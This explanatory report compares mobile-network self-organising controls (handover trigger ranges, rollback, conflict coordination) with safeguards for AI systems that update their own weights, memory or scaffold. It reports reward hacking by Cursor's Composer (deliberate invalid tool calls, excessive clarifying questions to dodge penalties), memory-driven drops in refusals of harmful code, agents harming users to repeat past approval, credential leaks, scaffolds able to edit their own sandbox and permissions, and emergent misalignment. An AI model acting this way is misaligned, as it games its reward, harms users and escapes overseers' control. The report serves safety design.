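# Mobile network change management as a model for AI systems that update themselves

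## How a mobile network adjusts itself

A self-organising network (SON) is a mobile network in which software adjusts live settings without a human deciding each change. Operators have used such software since 4G arrived, and they control it with limits on what it may adjust, staged rollout, and automatic rollback when service gets worse. AI systems that change their own weights, memory or code while in use pose a similar control problem, which the same safeguards might solve.

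### Cells, handovers and counters

A mobile network divides the area it covers into cells, each served by one set of antennas. A base station is the equipment, usually on a mast or a roof, that runs one or more cells. In a handover, the network passes a moving phone's connection from one cell to the next, ideally without dropping the call.

When a handover happens depends on configuration settings, the values stored in a base station that govern how it behaves. Transmit power is one, the tilt of the antenna another. For handovers the rule, somewhat simplified, is that the phone should move when

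N + c > S + m

where S is the signal strength of the cell now serving the phone, N is that of a neighbouring cell, m is a general margin and c is an offset for that particular pair of cells, all in decibels. With m at 3 and c at 0, the neighbour must be 3 decibels stronger, which is about twice the power. Raise c to 1 and a lead of 2 decibels will do, so phones move sooner. The point at which they move is the handover trigger.

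Base stations also keep counters, which are running tallies of events such as handovers attempted or handovers failed. The operator uses these counters to compute the key performance indicators (KPIs) by which it judges service, such as the share of calls dropped or the share of handovers that fail.

Engineers used to watch the KPIs, compare them with maps and their own experience, and change the settings themselves. According to O'Reilly's textbook *LTE Self-Organising Networks (SON)*, this work was slow, expensive and error-prone, and it required considerable expertise. The operators' alliance Next Generation Mobile Networks (NGMN) also complained that new systems went through "lengthy periods of instability" before they were properly tuned, and it wanted self-organising mechanisms ready before deployment began. The survey *From 4G to 5G* (Moysen and Giupponi, 2017) adds that each new generation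 of radio technology has more adjustable parameters, that these depend on one another in intricate ways, and that the number of base stations keeps growing.

### What the software does, and where it runs

The work falls into three tasks. The first, self-configuration, brings a new base station into service. Once powered on, the station finds its link to the rest of the network, connects, tests itself and reports its status. The software also chooses an identity number that lets phones tell the new cell from its neighbours. 4G has only 504 such numbers, so cells have to share them, and the software must pick one that does not clash with any nearby cell.

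Self-optimisation changes settings based on measurements while the network is running. It is the most important task for this report because it never finishes. Self-healing detects faults and limits the damage. A white paper by Nomor gives the examples of a base station that lowers its output power after a temperature failure and one that automatically reverts to its previous software version. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, began with self-configuration in Release 8, then added self-optimisation and self-healing in the next two releases.

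Within these tasks, each SON function is a control loop with one job, such as reducing failed handovers or moving phones out of crowded cells. Engineers call it a closed loop when it measures, decides, makes a change and measures again without human approval at each step.

Distributed SON runs the algorithm in the base station, close to the phones' reports, while centralised SON runs it in the operator's management system, which receives data from many cells at once. Hybrid designs split the algorithm between the two. Even in distributed SON, according to 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) for 5G networks* (2024), the management system switches each function on or off, sets its targets and permitted ranges, and afterwards evaluates whether the problem has gone away.

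3GPP standardises the measurements, the targets, the ranges and the off switch, but leaves the algorithm itself to vendors. An operator can therefore require a function to meet a target without knowing how the function does so. This is a large part of why the arrangement interests people who worry about AI systems, whose internal workings are also hard to inspect.

### One loop, all the way round

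Mobility robustness optimisation (MRO) is the SON function that reduces failed handovers. The management system first gives it a target, such as a maximum total handover failure rate, which 3GPP defines as handover-related failure events divided by all handover events. The system also limits how far the handover trigger may move, and then enables the function.

The function must next identify what is going wrong. 3GPP's general description of the 5G radio network distinguishes three kinds of failure. The base station can tell them apart by the time between the start of the last handover and the loss of connection, and by where the phone reappeared afterwards.

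| Failure | Time since the last handover | Cell where the phone reconnects | Natural correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too late | Long, or no recent handover at all | A different cell | Hand over sooner |
| Too early | Short | The cell it had just left | Hand over later |
| To the wrong cell | Short | A third cell, neither the old one nor the new | Change the offset for that pair of cells |

Evidence about a dropped connection can come from several reports. When a phone loses its link to base station A and reconnects at base station B, B can send A a failure indication, which A matches to its record of that phone. The phone may also hold a report, which the network collects later and which includes the time from the start of the last handover to the break. In the table, "long" and "short" mean that this time is above or below a threshold the operator sets, up to about 102 seconds. If the phone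 had just come to A from another base station whose settings were at fault, A can send that station a report so that the failure counts against the cell whose trigger caused it.

When a phone fails to restore its old connection but sets up a new one, the same break can trigger the analysis twice, and 3GPP's rule is to count it once. A phone can also lose its link because there is no signal, for example behind a hill. Changing the handover settings won't fix that, so 3GPP requires a way to separate mobility problems from gaps in coverage.

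Then the function moves the trigger. Suppose a cell beside a motorway records 2,000 handover events in a day and 60 failures, a rate of 3 per cent against a target of 2 per cent. Of these, 48 were too late, 8 were too early and 4 were to the wrong cell. Cars are evidently leaving the cell before the trigger starts the handover, so the function raises the offset by a decibel to make phones switch sooner. The next day, with the same number of handovers, 20 are too late, 14 are too early and 4 are to the wrong cell. The total falls to 38 failures, or 1.9 per cent, which meets the target.

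But early failures rose from 8 to 14. Every shift of the trigger trades one kind of failure against another, and a function that kept raising the offset would eventually cause more failures than it prevented. It would also produce more "ping-pongs", in which a phone switches to a neighbouring cell and comes straight back. A ping-pong need not drop the call, so the failure rate alone will not show it. This is why Moysen and Giupponi list fewer ping-pongs among the aims of MRO, alongside fewer dropped calls.

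The management system runs a slower loop around the one in the base station. It collects the same counters, checks whether the function is meeting its target, and if not, revises the target, the permitted range or the other control parameters. The function can change the trigger but not the target by which the operator judges it. 3GPP's procedure for MRO has no step for restoring the old trigger value after a bad change, so operators and vendors have to supply one themselves.

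A second complication is that MRO and the load-balancing function adjust the same handover trigger. Load balancing uses it to shift phones from crowded cells to emptier ones, and may move them to a quiet neighbour so early that some handovers fail. MRO then counts these too-early failures and moves the trigger back, and the crowding returns, even though both functions are working correctly. Moysen and Giupponi listed the coordination of SON functions among the problems still open in 2017.

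### From built-in functions to applications

The same survey found that the SON products then on sale were rather modest. Most ran on heuristics (rules of thumb written by engineers), and people still did many operations by hand, including most fault repairs. Operators also tended to get these functions as closed products from a single vendor.

A newer arrangement uses rApps, applications that run on the operator's management platform and act on the radio network through a standard interface called R1. rApps work at intervals of minutes to hours, as Sbeglia Nin explains in *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform*, and separate applications called xApps handle faster decisions. An rApp is in effect a centralised self-organising network (SON) function, except that the operator can buy the platform from one company and the algorithm from another.

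In July 2025 the American operator AT&T let an rApp from an outside developer optimise its live network, on a platform made by the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson. AT&T (2025) called this the first such deployment by any operator and said it followed extensive testing. The joint announcement, *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network* (Ericsson, 2025), does not name the developer, specify which settings the application changed, or report any results. The case is therefore good evidence that a large operator will let an outside developer's control loop act on paying customers' service, but it does not show how well the loop performed.

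Makers of rApps have since put more AI into them, and the number in Ericsson's directory grew from more than 60 at the time of the AT&T announcement to nearly 90 by February 2026. That month Ericsson (2026) also launched a service in which AI agents reason about the optimisation work and coordinate it, while the operator's staff give instructions in ordinary language. Vivo, a Brazilian operator, was the first to try it in the field. Ericsson says its AI optimisation products together reach 11 million cells, though this is the vendor's own figure.

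The Swiss operator Swisscom is proceeding more cautiously. The first three rApps in its programme with Ericsson find anomalies in the network and explain their causes, and the partners have put them through a validation phase before they go live. An application that reshapes cells comes only in the second phase of the plan, as described in Ericsson (2026). Introducing the monitoring applications first is an informal safeguard.

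AI has also started to write the loops. UKTIN's *AT&T, Aira Technologies and Ericsson mark an rApp world first* reports on an rApp produced by a generative AI tool, though it ran in a laboratory set up to closely resemble AT&T's network rather than in the network itself. On live systems, Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)*, describes closed loops at Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile that still work within guardrails defined by people. Ericsson and the Australian operator Telstra want to go further and are working towards systems that plan, validate and execute network changes, according to RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026). If one system both plans and validates a change, the operator gives up some of the separation in the handover loop, where the function adjusted the trigger and the management system kept control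 of the target.

### The four parts of a guarded loop

Any guarded loop, whether or not it involves radio engineering, has four parts: a proposer, a state, a gate and a way back. The proposer suggests the next change to the state. The gate is a test that the change must pass before it takes effect or spreads further. The way back restores an earlier state if the change turns out badly.

In the handover loop, the MRO function proposes changes to the state, which is the handover trigger. The permitted range acts as a simple gate because a value outside it never takes effect. The operator can add a stricter gate by checking the failure rate against the target before copying a change to more cells. Restoring the old value reverses the change.

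All of this is fairly easy in a network, mostly because the state is a single number with a known default and changing it doesn't change the proposer. The design of the guards matters much less. The MRO algorithm, for example, is the same after the trigger shifts by a decibel. An AI system that rewrites its own weights, memory or code may change the proposer along with the state. Nobody can tell by reading the new weights how far they have moved or in what direction, as they could with a trigger value. These differences raise the question of whether the guards still work when the loop adjusts an AI system.

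## AI systems that change themselves while in use

The state of an AI system is far larger than a handover trigger and is stored in several places. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern AI agent as a foundation model (a large, general-purpose neural network) joined to a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that let the model act. Other researchers call the scaffold a harness. An AI system is self-updating if its own operation changes any of these parts during use.

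Their survey of the field divides updates into changes to the model, which are slower but more stable, and changes to the scaffold, which are usually faster and easier to reverse. The survey counts memory as part of the scaffold, but anyone trying to control such a system should monitor the weights, the memory and the rest of the scaffold separately. An agent may add to its memory after every task, often for a single user, whereas edits to the code around the model are rarer and may affect every user.

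### How each kind of update happens

A model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine its output. To update them during use, the developer's software records what the model did and how people responded, then turns each response into a score. The software calculates how to change the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the developer replaces the running model with the updated one. Users notice no change until then. The developer can save the old weights in a file called a checkpoint and reload them exactly.

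Stored knowledge includes memories of past sessions, collections of documents that the system searches, and skills it has learned. After a task, the agent saves a record or summary. When a new task arrives, software finds relevant entries and adds them to the model's prompt, so an entry can affect the very next request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a version in which agents save interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieve those closest in meaning to the current task.

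For the scaffold, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, write the update as

H(k) = Update(H(k−1), B(k))

where H(k−1) is the current scaffold and B(k) is a batch of tasks that the agent has just run with it, including the outcomes and any feedback. The update step diagnoses what went wrong, proposes an edit, assesses it and either accepts or rejects it. If it accepts nothing, the old scaffold stays. Some edits change only text that the model reads, such as its instructions. Others change executable parts, such as a tool or the loop that decides when the agent stops. In their account the scaffold also contains the sandbox, the permissions and the logs, so a system free to edit all of its scaffold could edit its own restraints.

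In one case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in a simulated office on spreadsheets from different regional branches. It wrote tools for looking up and summarising entries and kept them for later tasks. On the first task, the number of tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the work took 55 per cent longer because the agent had to build the tools first. The savings began with the second task, and after five tasks they came to about 110,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 23 seconds.

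Scaffold edits can matter more than the choice of model. Optimising the scaffold and skills of the small model GPT-5.4-nano, with its weights fixed, raised its score on a benchmark of spreadsheet problems from 30 to 78 per cent. The stronger GPT-5.5 scored 37 per cent without this optimisation.

| What changes | When it takes effect | Whom it reaches | Exact earlier copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | After training and deployment, a matter of hours at the fastest | Everyone served by that version | Yes, as a checkpoint |
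| Stored knowledge | At the next request that retrieves the entry | Whoever shares the store, often one user | Yes, if someone takes a snapshot before the change |
| Rest of the scaffold | At the next run that loads the edit | Whoever runs that copy, from one user to all | Yes, with ordinary version control |

All three allow an exact copy, but restoring it does not undo what the system has done since the copy was made. They differ more in what people can learn by comparing two copies. People can inspect instructions, memory records and code directly, but explaining why two checkpoints behave differently may take controlled experiments, as Wei and colleagues point out.

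The three can also overlap. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, by Ye, Dong and colleagues, proposes a method that extracts reusable knowledge from records of users' sessions and then trains it into the model's weights. A lesson starts as a readable entry that someone could delete and ends up spread across billions of weights.

### Online learning at Cursor

Of the three, routine changes to the weights are the hardest to manage. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes this to trust as well as tooling, since a team needs good answers on privacy, data poisoning, regression testing and rollback before it lets a deployed model change routinely. The commentary speculates that the practice will become common first where volume is high and feedback is clear.

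The code editor Cursor fits that description well. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that the model was handling over 400 million requests a day and learning from which suggestions people accepted. The method is reinforcement learning, in which training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

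0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless that chance is above 25 per cent. The real reward is more complicated, and also takes account of how long the suggestion is. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

This kind of training estimates how to improve a model from that model's own actions, so it works properly only on data from the current version. After each update, Cursor collects that data by releasing the new version to users. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, a version that served all users would handle roughly 30 million requests before the next one replaced it. The method relies on frequent releases, so holding each version back for observation would delay the data needed for the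 next update.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar approach to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and deploys it if the results are good.

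This is a guarded loop. The proposed change comes from training on users' reactions, the weights are the state, and the evaluation suites are the gate. But the evaluations have to fit inside the five hours along with every other step, which rules out lengthy testing by people.

Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no sample sizes. All three figures measure user satisfaction rather than the safety of the code.

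Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Jackson and colleagues report that its training software originally discarded any example containing an invalid call, so such calls could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as failures.

The second, subtler problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

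Both are cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases this risk, but argue that reward hacking is also less likely to succeed there, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. That is a fair point about failures that users can see. A programmer notices at once when the model asks a question instead of writing the code, but may not discover a security flaw for months.

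These are the developer's own accounts. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and later renamed the product Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The product has kept its agent harness, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The five-hour cycle is good evidence of what a company could do with a live product in spring 2026, but the product may no longer work that way.

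### Safety drift from accumulated memory

Persistent memory is much easier for a developer to implement than live training because the weights don't change. OpenClaw, for example, is one of a class of agents that run in the user's own computing environment, with continuous access to files, credentials and outside services. It keeps its memory in plain text files, which it reads and writes directly. The user can read these files in full, but it is hard to predict from the text how it will affect the agent's behaviour.

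In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model, work on a standard set of software bugs for three rounds. The agent summarised strategies from its attempts as it went, while the model's weights stayed the same. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests without the strategies in its prompt, but only 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, and in the remaining quarter it neither refused nor succeeded.

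Prompt length may explain part of this, because adding memory makes the prompt longer. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested several agents with different amounts of padding in their prompts and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably with length. At the same length, some models refused more and others less. Comparing agents with and without memory therefore cannot separate the effect of the memory's content from the effect of a longer prompt.

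In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had scored well before, even though it was against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The histories were artificial and these models are no longer current, so the 60 per cent figure is not a prediction of how often current systems would do this. The mechanism is still worrying because the models went wrong by following an accurate record of what had pleased people.

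The same team also found that agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76 per cent of cases and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93 per cent of the time. When models updated their weights by training on coding tasks they had generated, safety scores declined in every model. Measurements at every tenth training step showed that the decline was gradual.

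Testing whether memory itself causes the violations requires a more careful design. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) first show how easy it is to blame memory by mistake. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, from the period when it was nearing collapse. Violations accumulated over time, but they also did so for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

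So they held the test fixed and varied only the memory. They built up the memory from the first ℓ interactions, took a read-only copy, and ran the same set of requests against it for larger and larger values of ℓ. Every request also went to the same model without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if

- the answer with memory was unsafe,
- the answer without memory was safe, and
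- they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

The measure is the share of test requests that meet all three conditions. This share tended to rise with ℓ across eight memory designs and three office settings, with no attacker involved. Shuffling the order of the interactions made little difference, which suggests that the accumulated content is the main cause.

Some of the failures are fairly ordinary. In one, an agent read two legitimate, correct emails about severance pay, one giving £15,000 and the other £25,000, and accurately summarised them as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

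Al-Tawaha and colleagues used an AI judge to label the office answers, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91 per cent of the time. One of their two sets contained only requests that had already caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot, so its rates don't show how often such failures happen in practice. The randomly chosen set showed the same upward trend at lower rates, which is better evidence that the effect is real.

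Prompt length alone cannot explain the office results, because the unsafe content had to come from memory. The cause is less clear for OpenClaw-type agents. In tests of these agents, the researchers planted fake credentials and checked whether they appeared in the agent's answers, files or logs. Exposure again rose as memory grew, and one of the two causes they propose is that safety instructions become less effective as the surrounding text gets longer. Deleting bad entries helps if the content is the cause, but if length is the cause, the operator has to keep the memory short.

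Memory does not necessarily make an agent less safe. *RedDebate* (2025) stores feedback about unsafe answers in long-term memory so that agents will avoid repeating them. On ordinary trivia questions, this did not reduce accuracy much or cause many needless refusals. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that uses what the agent has retrieved to predict violations before the agent answers. It caught 97 to 98 per cent of violations in held-out tests, but that figure does not measure how often it would raise false alarms.

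### Where ordinary releases end

All developers update their models, so frequent change alone does not make a system self-updating. In an ordinary release, the developer chooses the training material, trains the model, approves it and ships it, and the weights do not change until the next release. Cursor released Composer 2.5 this way in May 2026, after training it on synthetic tasks such as restoring a feature that an agent had deliberately removed from a working program. The five-hour versions of Composer, by contrast, learned from people using the previous version.

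Wei and colleagues offer a workable test for whether a system updates itself. The system must use feedback from its own operation to produce changes, it must keep the means of producing more, and the accepted changes must carry over into later runs. They wrote the test for scaffolds, but it applies just as well to weights. They also allow for a person having to approve each change, so the live-trained Composer counts as self-updating even though Cursor checks every version before release.

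A model with fixed weights that writes its own notes is harder to classify. Wei and colleagues hold that merely adding to a log under fixed rules does not revise the scaffold, but learning a reusable procedure can. This definition makes sense for studying how agents improve, but it is too narrow for keeping them safe, as two examples from Al-Tawaha and colleagues illustrate.

In one case, an assistant at a medical practice stores accurate information about a diabetic patient and months later copies it into a reply to another patient. In another, a programmer's assistant writes itself a note on how to run a health check, follows the note in a later session and exposes credentials. Only the second assistant learns a procedure, but both do harm because of something they wrote earlier. A system is self-updating if what it writes today can change what it does in a later session, whatever form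 the notes take. A scratchpad that disappears when the task ends doesn't count, and neither does a log that no later run reads.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) objects that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold rewritten between two assessments goes unexamined. The paper reasons that if the quality of an agent's work starts at V and cannot exceed B, the gains from all rounds of revision cannot add up to more than B − V and must eventually shrink towards zero. But an agent with frozen weights may still widen the range of changes it can make, for example by writing a script that lets it test patches it could not test before. Freezing the weights would then guarantee an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour in the meantime, which matters for any rule that covers only the weights.

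They could settle this by holding the model fixed and adding abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they have not run that experiment. Their data show gains levelling off, but programmers who worked before AI tools existed show the same pattern, so the cause is still unclear. The case for auditing more than the weights doesn't depend on their theory. One Qwen agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests and another refused 54.4 per cent, yet an audit that checked only the weights would have treated them as the same system.

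## Limits on what the loop may change

An operator's first safeguard against its own software is to decide, before switching on a self-organizing network (SON) function, which setting the function may adjust, how far and how often. These limits make up the adjustment range, which the operator can enforce without understanding the algorithm. But a range is useful only if someone can say what a change of a given size means, which is hard for a model with billions of weights.

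### The handover range

3GPP's *Management services for SON* gives the operator four controls over handover optimisation:

- a switch that turns the function on or off,
- targets, such as a maximum handover failure rate,
- a maximum deviation of the handover trigger, with legal values from −20 to 20 in units of 0.5 decibels, so at most 10 decibels either way, and
- a minimum time between changes, from 0 to 604,800 seconds, which is a week.

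The switch only turns the function on or off, and the target only gives it something to aim at, so the last two are what limit its changes. The ranges allowed for them are too wide to protect anyone on their own, so the operator has to choose narrower ones. For example, under the simplified handover rule with a margin of 3 decibels, an offset of 10 would send phones to a neighbouring cell 7 decibels weaker than their current one, which is about a fifth of the power.

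An operator may also want to allow a larger change in one direction than in the other. The standard at first had a single limit for both directions. 3GPP's *Correct handover trigger*, a request to amend the standard, argued that operators need to set the lower and upper limits differently. By 2024, 3GPP listed separate low and high limits for load balancing, which adjusts the same trigger.

Suppose the motorway cell has a default offset of 0, and the operator allows anything from −2 to +3 decibels with at most one change a day. 3GPP leaves the size of each step to the vendor, so suppose the algorithm moves half a decibel at a time. If it makes its first change on a Monday and always pushes upwards, it reaches +3 on Saturday and can then only stay there or come back down. The offset can take only eleven values, so engineers could simulate all of them before enabling the function. The one-day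 wait also gives the operator a day of counter data on each step before the next one.

Why stop at +3? Each cell has its own offset towards the other. Let a be the offset from cell A towards cell B, b the offset from B towards A, and m the margin that both use. A phone moves from A to B when B is stronger by more than m − a, and moves back when A is stronger by more than m − b. Both conditions can hold at once if

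a + b > 2m

When m is 3, two offsets of 3 add up to 6, the largest safe total. Two offsets of 4 add up to 8, and a phone that receives the two cells at nearly equal strength would then switch back and forth between them for as long as it stayed there. This could happen even if each offset were within its own range.

3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the general description of the 5G radio network, deals with this partly by negotiation. Before a cell changes the trigger for load balancing, it informs its neighbour of the new setting and the reason. The neighbour can refuse, and its refusal may include the range of changes it would accept.

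### Distance from the default

The most useful detail for AI is that 3GPP measures the maximum deviation from the default point of operation, which the operator's management system assigns, and not from the trigger's last value. In the load-balancing negotiation, a cell expresses its proposal as a difference from the current value, but the result must still fall within the operator's range. Because that range is measured from the default, small steps cannot add up to a large departure from it.

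If the operator had limited only the size of each step, sixty daily steps of half a decibel could have moved the trigger 30 decibels from its starting value, a thousandfold difference in power.

Suppose an AI system updates itself 500 times, which would take about fifteen weeks at Composer's five-hour cycle. The developer compares each version only with the previous one and accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by at most 0.1 percentage points. A system that began by refusing 99.4 per cent of these requests could end by refusing 49.4 per cent without breaking the rule. The developer would probably not notice the decline, because on a test of 1,000 harmful requests, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.24 points at the start, more than twice the drop allowed per update. Comparing each version with the original on the same test would reveal the decline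 long before the last update.

This is the worst case because it assumes that every update moves the system in the same direction. If updates of equal size went in random directions, the typical distance after 500 of them would be about 22 steps (the square root of 500). But a steady signal, such as users' approval, can keep pushing a system that learns from it in one direction. The theory of gates covers how a series of updates can lower true quality even when each one passes its test.

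Some measures of change accumulate faster still. Developers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. If a model's output were a single number following a bell curve of fixed width σ, moving its average by δ would give a divergence of

δ² / 2σ²

Because δ is squared, 500 equal updates in the same direction produce 250,000 times the divergence of a single update. A limit of 0.0001 per update would allow a total divergence of 25 from the original.

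Both kinds of limit already exist in machine learning. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman and colleagues, 2015) restricts how far each training step may move a system from its previous version, which keeps training stable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) subtracts a penalty from the model's reward in proportion to its divergence from the model that training started with. Like the handover trigger, this penalty is measured against a reference version, but it does not cap divergence, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of it.

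An anchor also has to stay fixed until a change in the network, such as a new cell nearby, requires a new default. If the operator instead reset the default each month to the trigger's current value, the limit would again be relative, and the trigger could move by up to 3 decibels each month. An AI developer who makes the latest version the new reference after every good quarter does the same thing. Each change of reference should therefore require fresh approval, with a comparison against both the original and the latest version.

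A fixed range will eventually block a learning system's good changes along with its bad ones. This is less of a problem for a handover trigger, which has a best value somewhere within a few decibels and little reason to move further once the function has found it. But people want a learning system to keep improving, and 500 useful updates may take it a long way from where it started. When the range blocks a good change, the developer must either stop the learning or seek a new approval.

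### Two functions, one trigger

A range limits each function, but two functions can still work against each other within it. Load balancing and handover optimisation move the same trigger and can undo each other's changes. The waiting time may do little to prevent this. 3GPP defines it as the interval between two changes that the handover function makes, and repeats that wording in its load-balancing table. Read literally, this definition means that a change by load balancing does not start the waiting time.

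In 3GPP's *Concepts and background*, functions conflict when they try to change the same or associated settings and at least one may miss its target as a result. Associated settings include the settings of neighbouring cells, as well as the power, direction and tilt of a single antenna.

Frenzel (2016), in *Objective-Driven Operations of Self-Organizing Networks*, describes the usual remedy, in which each function sends its proposed change to a coordinator before acting. The coordinator checks for conflicts and accepts or rejects the change. The alternative is to let changes through, watch for trouble and reverse the ones that conflict. Coordinating first can hold up too many useful changes, while coordinating afterwards leaves customers with worse service until someone reverses the conflicting ones.

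Some conflicts between functions have a technical answer. A function that compensates for a failed cell should go before one that fine-tunes a healthy network. A function that changes a cell's size should go before handover optimisation, which would otherwise have to run twice. Frenzel argues that the conflict between load balancing and handover optimisation has no technical answer, because it depends on whether the operator cares more about throughput or reliable handovers. A coordinator could in principle merge the two requests into a better third one, but that would require knowing how both functions work, and vendors sell them as black boxes.

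In *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, Adamczyk and Kliks (2023) simulated 19 base stations and 380 moving users, with one application optimising handovers and another balancing load. A coordinator gave priority to each application in turn. This stopped them from working against each other, but neither setting reduced both handovers and blocked calls. When handover optimisation had priority, total handovers fell by over 7 per cent, but the network blocked more calls because crowded cells could not shed their load. When load balancing had priority, blocked calls fell by over 7 per cent, but almost every other measure got worse, including dropped connections.

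In this simulation, one application changed the offset, while the other changed the margin and the time for which a neighbour must stay stronger before the phone moves. All three parameters affect where a handover happens, so the coordinator needs a list of related parameters. If nobody knows that two settings are linked, the coordinator can only wait for a KPI to fall and then look for recent changes that might explain it. Engineers have had more success with direct conflicts, which are easier to handle because two applications request different values for the same parameter. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) resolved only direct conflicts, using real equipment in a Virginia testbed.

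Not every conflict is worth intervening in. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated four applications and found that handover optimisation and load balancing clashed more severely than any other pair. Their coordinator intervened immediately in about 20 per cent of conflicts, deferred a decision in 67 per cent and ignored the rest. Each intervention brought 3.9 times as much net benefit, on their own scale, as under a policy of always intervening. But the coordinator intervened much less often, so its average net benefit across all conflicts was lower, at 0.027 against 0.034.

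A self-updating AI system can have the same problem. Suppose one process updates the weights so that the system asks fewer clarifying questions, while another saves a note in memory that users like to be consulted before large edits. Both processes work as intended and stay within their limits, but their changes conflict. A coordinator could easily catch two processes that edit the same instruction file. But it has no list of which weights, notes and instructions affect the same behaviour, so it could find most conflicts only after they occur.

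### What a range would be for an AI system

A developer could limit a self-updating system in at least five ways, and could combine them.

| Limit | How to enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on weight change | Compute the distance between the new weights and those of the reference version | Which behaviour the permitted change affects |
| Cap on divergence | Run both versions on the same prompts and compare their output probabilities | Prompts that are not in the sample |
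| Frozen components | Train only a small added part and leave the rest alone | How far the small part can steer the whole |
| Permissions for memory writes | Let the storage software reject writes to protected entries or beyond a set size | What the permitted entries lead the model to do |
| List of editable files | Set file permissions from an account the agent cannot use | What the permitted code does when it runs |

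The last two limits are most like the handover range, because ordinary software outside the model can enforce them exactly. They also address the most obvious danger, which is that the loop could change its own controls. The scaffold may include the sandbox, the permissions and the logs, so a sensible list of permitted changes would exclude all three and the list itself.

However, permissions give little indication of a change's consequences. The office agent that promised an employee £20,000 in severance pay had stored two accurate emails that any reasonable permission would have allowed.

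A minimum time between changes would, in theory, be fairly easy to apply to AI systems that update themselves. A developer could allow one release a day, or let an agent turn its notes into permanent skills only after a certain number of sessions. Cursor's method would work less well under such a limit because it depends on fresh data from the newest version.

### Small changes with large effects

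Caps on weight changes and frozen components rest on the assumption that a small change in parameters makes a small change in behaviour. A small enough change to a network's weights can only change its output probabilities slightly. But a cap tight enough to guarantee this would probably prevent the network from learning anything useful, so the assumption has to hold for the larger changes that developers actually make.

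Experiments in 2025 suggest that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of data. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers, for example that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and about 6 per cent of the time on a broader set. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

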